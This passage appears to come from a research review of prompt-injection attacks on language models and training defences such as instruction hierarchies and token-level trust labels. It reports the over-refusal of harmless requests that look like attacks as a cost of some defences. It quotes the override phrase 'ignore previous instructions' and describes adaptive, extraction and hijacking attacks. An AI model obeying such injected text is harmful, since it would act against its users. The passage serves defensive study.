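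These correlations describe the side effects of successful attacks, but they don't show that overlap between classes lets an attacker move the activations so far with such a small change to the pixels. The correlation of 0.16 also suggests that overlap in the output layer explains little about attacks on classifiers with as many dimensions as classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. To establish its role in ordinary classifiers, researchers would need to reduce superposition in every layer of one, without adversarial training, and measure whether attacks become harder.

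### Attack success rates for language models

An attacker can put any text in a prompt injection, but a model that gave outside text no authority would ignore every command in it. Searching through possible injections therefore directly tests whether the model uses the text's role when other cues conflict with it.

A fixed benchmark covers only a small sample of these texts. Suppose a model obeys one phrasing in 1,000. A benchmark of 200 random phrasings would show no failure 82% of the time, while an attacker who tried 2,000 would find at least one 86% of the time. An adaptive attacker, who uses each response to choose the next attempt, would usually need fewer attempts. Models also get better at resisting fixed attacks as developers train against them. TechFeed reports that Claude models had almost saturated one injection benchmark before Anthropic replaced it with one developed with the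 security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. The table combines results from several tests, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
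| Claude Opus 4.8 | New benchmark, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | New benchmark, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the last two from TechFeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time instead of 63%. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and we can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker from the single-attempt rate alone.

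Results from browser agents show how much the attacker's strength matters. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Individual attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards added around it. VentureBeat describes a later test in which the rates without safeguards were 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. The Opus and Sonnet rates are almost four times those of their predecessors in the earlier test, most likely because the attacks had become stronger. Safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, but that improvement isn't evidence that the model itself distinguishes users from web pages.

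By August 2026, attacks on browser agents had become much less successful. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. In coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) gives success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

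TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from an August 3 update. Injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. An automated attacker called GPT-Red, which posed as a user and tried to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's and don't give the probability of a successful attack in normal use.

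### Following the source or recognising an attack

A model can resist prompt injections because it gives outside text no authority, or because it has learned what injections look like. Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case of the second in image classifiers. When the allowed perturbation (ε) was large, networks trained on single-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce, but had no robustness to projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. A test that used only single-step attacks would have missed the problem.

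The new injection benchmark has a milder version of this weakness. It uses 1,130 broadly effective attacks, so the 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by designing each attempt for that model. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks designed for the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while attacks found by equally long searches on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%. Low success rates for adaptive attackers, such as the 0.41% against Fable 5, are better evidence of a general defence if the attacker can invent new kinds of attack. An attacker that only recombines known techniques may never try anything outside what the model has learned to recognise.

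Resistance to prompt injection also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports that, against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface. If the model had learned a general rule that outside text has no authority, that rule should apply in both settings. The model may have learned separate defences for each setting, or the source of text may be harder to identify in a screenshot.

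Attack success rates alone can't show whether a model follows role tags or rejects anything resembling an attack, because nearly all of them come from tests with hostile commands in outside text. Both kinds of model could score 0%. They should behave differently when a web page contains a harmless command, such as a request to answer in French. The model that follows tags would ignore it, while the one that recognises attacks would probably obey. They should also differ when a real user makes a legitimate request phrased like an injection. An adaptive attacker could make the harmless-command test harder by searching only among such commands, where recognising malice doesn't help the model.

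## Training changes that make a distinction necessary

A successful attack shows that a model doesn't reliably take into account where a text came from, but not why. Changing the training can help narrow down the cause. If a network of the same size learns the distinction when its data or architecture requires it, and loses little ordinary ability, then the original model didn't fail for lack of total capacity.

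### When style stops being enough

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training cases in which tag and style always agree. A model that obeys whatever sounds like a user gets all 1,000 right. The developer then changes 100 of the cases so that the cues conflict and the correct response follows the tag. The style-only rule now gets 900 right. Its lowest possible loss rises from 0 to 0.325 per case, which it reaches by giving its answer a probability of 0.9. Reading the tag removes that loss, so Δ is 0.325, about 40 times the limit of 0.008 calculated earlier for rare conflicts.

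A model can still reach 100% without using the tag. If all 100 conflicts contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", it can follow style except where that phrase appears. Each new kind of attack would require another exception, but the rule based on the tag would stay the same, which is why varied conflicts discourage memorisation. To detect memorised exceptions, the developer has to test the model on kinds of attack kept out of training.

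The conflicts also have to include both web pages that sound like users and user requests that sound like web pages. If all 100 are web pages that sound like users, a model can get everything right by obeying only when both the tag and the style indicate a user. It would then ignore a real user whose request reads like a web page or an attack. With 50 conflicts of each kind, the style-only rule still scores 90%, the rule that requires both cues scores 95%, and only the rule that follows the tag scores 100%.

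### Two shortcuts to the system role

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model to separate the system message, which sets a task, from the user message, which here contains only data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples built from 50 system instructions and deliberately ambiguous user text. For instance, one system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

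The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't learn to recognise them. The tests used attacks from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust, on a model whose system message told it to check a password. The table shows how often the model resisted.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | First dataset | With swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% |
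| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, prompt extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

One failure on an easy attack suggested that the model had learned from the first dataset to identify roles by type of task. A user asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and return the sentence if it was correct, and the model did so instead of checking the password. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that had always appeared in system messages during training. To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. A model that followed the role should have changed its answers, but this model's answers stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data produced the improvement in the last column.

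The improved model had a second shortcut, which seems to have been giving special authority to whatever came first. When the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction, the model often obeyed the user instead. On one type of attack, the first insertion cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did less damage when they came after the instruction. To separate the effect of distance from that of meaning, the researchers inserted empty tokens in one test and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position in another. In both tests, the model followed the system instruction less and less as it moved further from the start.

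The swapped examples fixed the first shortcut but not the second because they broke only one correlation. In the first dataset, the tag, the type of task and the position all identified the system instruction. Swapping the contents made the type of task uninformative, but the instruction to follow still came at the very beginning of every prompt, so a rule based on position still fit all the data. Adding examples with sentences in front of the instruction reduced this problem too, but a researcher can write such examples only after discovering the shortcut.

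#### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues made the boundary between roles easier to detect. A language model receives a position number with each token. They added a constant, d, to every position number in the user message, leaving the order within each message unchanged. If the last system token is number 8 and d is 512, the first user token is number 521 instead of 9.

Llama trained on the first dataset with this change had 62% resistance to TensorTrust extraction, compared with 33% under ordinary fine-tuning. Its resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%, and one of its Gandalf scores fell from 90% to 85%. For Gemma 2 9B, resistance to extraction rose from 70% to 92% and resistance to hijacking from 37% to 50%. Training the embeddings of the role markers themselves had little effect. After training on the swapped examples, models with the gap also handled sentences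 inserted before the instruction better. Llama's accuracy on honest password attempts was slightly lower, at 96% to 97% compared with 98% under ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither the examples nor the size of the network had changed, so the gain can't have come from extra capacity or new conflicts. The gap made the intended cue more available, in the sense used for the circle and square experiments, and the trained model relied on it more. However, the gap is itself a positional cue. If the training prompts were short, a system prompt longer than 512 tokens would reach position numbers that only user text had in training. Testing such prompts would show whether the model had learned the boundary or only a looser version of the distance rule.

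### Training on conflicting instructions

OpenAI had already tried to teach models about roles directly. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools. They then generated training examples with compatible instructions and others with conflicting ones. For the compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different messages and trained the model to satisfy every part. For the conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

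Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data. Its robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. Its general capabilities were comparable to those of a model trained without the hierarchy, but it more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. They expected stronger attacks to keep working.

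Those results don't show that the model used the role, because the attacks always appeared in the lower-ranked message. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built in a similar way, then tested it on chatbots with rules about what to refuse. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rules, either in the system message, where it has the developer's authority, or in the user message, where it has none. The original model refused 74% of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 100% when it was in the user message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.2% and 99.8%, so the model had become more resistant to the attack but less sensitive to the role. Wang and colleagues were reconstructing OpenAI's method, so OpenAI's own model may have behaved differently.

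#### Conflicts that adapt to the model

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes later OpenAI training data designed to discourage shortcuts. Each task, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, would be easy without a conflicting message, and a short program checks the answer. During reinforcement learning, another model writes the conflicting message by testing drafts on the current version of the model being trained and revising them, much as adversarial training creates new altered images for an image classifier.

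After training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a separate exercise, 127 paid testers refined their attacks against each model. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. The model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. An attacker model trained against the finished version still gradually found more successful attacks.

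One set of tasks supplies conflicts in the opposite direction by rewarding the model for complying with harmless requests that another model has rewritten to look forbidden. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have missed these losses and preferred the training set without the tasks. The results roughly match the prediction in the worked example for a model that obeys only when every cue is reassuring.

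Some later work trains models on compatible and conflicting versions of similar requests. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues generate both kinds of context for each seed request. The conflicts include ordinary disagreements, such as a developer who wants JSON and a user who wants plain text. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on compatible and conflicting pairs of instructions, and prompts the model to reason about how the two relate before it answers.

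*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared that second method with simple prompting on Qwen3-8B. The results are relevant to whether the model already had the distinction but didn't use it.

| Qwen3-8B | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6% | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Prompt to respect the hierarchy | 88.8% | 48.9% | 27.5% |
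| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 86.3% | 47.6% | 51.7% |

In a single turn, the prompt helped Qwen as much as the training did, so the untrained model could already tell the system message from the user message well enough to act on the difference. Over several turns, the prompt had almost no effect, while the training doubled the score. The same kind of prompt didn't help Llama 3.1 8B in a single turn and made it perform worse over several. Failing to use an existing representation therefore explains part of Qwen's problem, but it doesn't explain the problem in general.

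#### Which conflicts to include

Variety in the training conflicts matters even when the conflicts look nothing like real use. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that existing datasets included conflicts over constraints, such as format or length, but none in which two messages set different tasks. They built 9,544 examples in which each message asks the model to transform the other. For example, the system message might ask the model to enclose the user's message in tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Code computes the right and wrong answers to each example.

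Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a share of performance on the same task without the conflict. Training on these examples alone raised that share by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, on tests that included access rules and injections in tool output. Average ability on tasks without conflicts rose 1.7 points for Qwen and fell 1.1 for Gemma. When the examples were added to 6,306 existing ones, Qwen scored 18.0 points higher and Gemma 10.5 points higher than with the existing ones alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of that gain may come from the amount of data. The researchers didn't test attacks adapted to their models.

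Every transformation can appear in either role, so a model can't use the type of task as a shortcut, but it can still use position. If the system message always comes first, a model that follows the first instruction does as well in training as one that follows the system's. The message with more authority also tends to come first in normal conversations, so benchmarks may not distinguish the two rules. Putting a genuine system instruction after a user's conflicting one would distinguish them.

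### Marking every token as instruction or data

Another approach changes what the network receives. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark every token of data by rotating its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. The method takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since x₁·(−x₂) + x₂·x₁ = 0. The word "send" therefore has one embedding in a user's request and another in an email. This adds no parameters to the network.

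The researchers then fine-tuned models on 51,800 ordinary instructions, without any attacks. They trained comparison models on the same examples, with explicit markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. The main test places an unrelated command in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and models score higher if they carry it out only when it is in the instruction part. Scores rose by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 (Mistral 7B).

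All attacks were new to these models. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for injections hidden in text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for those hidden in code. On two other sets, the rates fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. One test of direct attacks by users showed no change. In the first evaluation, ordinary ability stayed mostly the same, but Mistral carried out legitimate commands in 25.3% of cases, down from 45.0%.

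Zverev and colleagues also tested causation. When they gave the injected command its normal embeddings and left the rest of the data rotated, the model carried out the command almost twice as often. The command's text was the same in both conditions, so the rotation itself must affect the behaviour. This comes closer than the role probes did to showing that the model uses the distinction when the true label and the wording conflict, because the test separates the two.

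Labeling each token isn't always enough. An earlier method adds a learned vector to the embeddings of each role, and in the same experiments it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary markers. With this method, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input, but in later layers it did little better than it did on the ordinary model. Liu and colleagues found that the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on conflicts within one turn from 15.1% to 26.8%, but lowered its score on conflicts across several turns from 31.2% to 12.6%. It also reduced accuracy when nothing conflicted.

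#### Changing a millionth of the network

Rotation requires retraining all the weights, and later tests found a larger drop in performance than the original ones. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b. The model kept its accuracy on questions asked alone but lost much of it when five worked examples came first, and it became almost unable to call tools. The original training used single requests, so it included neither situation.

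Their own method leaves the existing weights fixed and adds a few trainable gates to every attention head. Attention heads control how much a transformer draws on each earlier token, and the gates can reduce a head's attention to tokens that software has labelled untrusted. For gpt-oss-20b, this means training 18,432 parameters, about one for every million weights. The table compares the method with SecAlign, which fine-tunes far more parameters on the same examples. The attack column gives the highest success rate achieved by attacker models trained with reinforcement learning.

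| Model | Defence | Attack success | MMLU-Pro with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 97% | 68.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | SecAlign | 85% | 59.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Attention gates | 10% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 82% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Attention gates | 1% | 54.8% |

SecAlign scored low because the fine-tuned Llama often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question, and in conversations it kept returning to an earlier request. It had probably learned to follow the first instruction, as Llama 3 8B had in the password experiment. The gates couldn't implement that rule because they depend only on trust labels, not position. Limiting what training could change therefore prevented a shortcut that a more flexible method learned from the same data.

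The result is strong evidence that the network wasn't short of parameters, since adding so few made such a difference. Like last-layer retraining, the method mostly changes how a network uses features it already has. But software supplies the trust label to the gates, so their success doesn't show that the original network had represented the tag cleanly.

The defence also lowered Llama's task completion rate on one agent benchmark from 33.7% to 18.3%. With the gates, gpt-oss-20b reported injections 3% of the time, down from 11%, apparently because most heads now attended less to the suspicious text. An attacker with access to the weights could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computation as against the undefended model. The attacker models may have done badly partly because they had too little feedback. The one trained directly against the gates rarely succeeded,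 so it had little to learn from.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar gain from another architecture that tracks where tokens come from. The success rates of two attacks that used the weights of Llama 3 8B, each with 2,000 optimisation steps, fell from about 50% to 1.4% and 0.9%.

All these designs depend on correct labels from outside the model. If a user wants an agent to follow the installation instructions on a web page, a fixed boundary between instructions and data would wrongly treat them as data. In metadata conditioning, models that always received a source label got worse at working without one. A model that relies on trust labels may similarly learn little about judging sources for itself.

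### Taking capacity away

The reverse experiment restricts what a network can represent and observes which features disappear. Researchers have tried this on reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, proposed in 2024 that an information bottleneck could stop such models from relying on features irrelevant to human preferences. In its general form, this method trains a compressed representation Z to maximise

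I(Z; Y) − β·I(Z; X)

Here X is the input, Y is the human preference, and I is the information that one variable carries about another. A larger β increases the penalty on every retained bit.

Whether the penalty removes a feature depends on how much the feature helps predict preferences, not on its importance for safety. For example, if an independent warning sign appears in 1% of answers, storing whether it is present takes 0.081 bits per answer. If the sign supplies 0.01 bits about the preference, dropping it improves the objective once β exceeds 0.01/0.081, or about 0.12. The same threshold applies to a spurious feature with the same numbers.

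*Compression at a Cost* (Liu and Shukla, ICML 2026 workshop) examined what the bottleneck removes from reward models trained on safety preferences. Liu and Shukla trained sparse autoencoders on the activations just before and after the bottleneck and tracked which features survived at different values of β. Compression removed the spurious structure completely, but it also weakened features relevant to safety. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, ordinary models had a higher average score than the best compressed one.

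The study shows that a tight enough limit on information can damage useful distinctions, but it doesn't establish that language models normally work near such a limit. Unlike a language model, a reward model reduces a whole answer to one score, so it has no other use for a feature that barely affects that score. A weaker feature may also still be used, as it was in the networks that computed easy and hard features equally well. A closer test for role tags would be to train language models on the same varied conflicts while narrowing one layer step by step, and find the width at which they stop following the tag.
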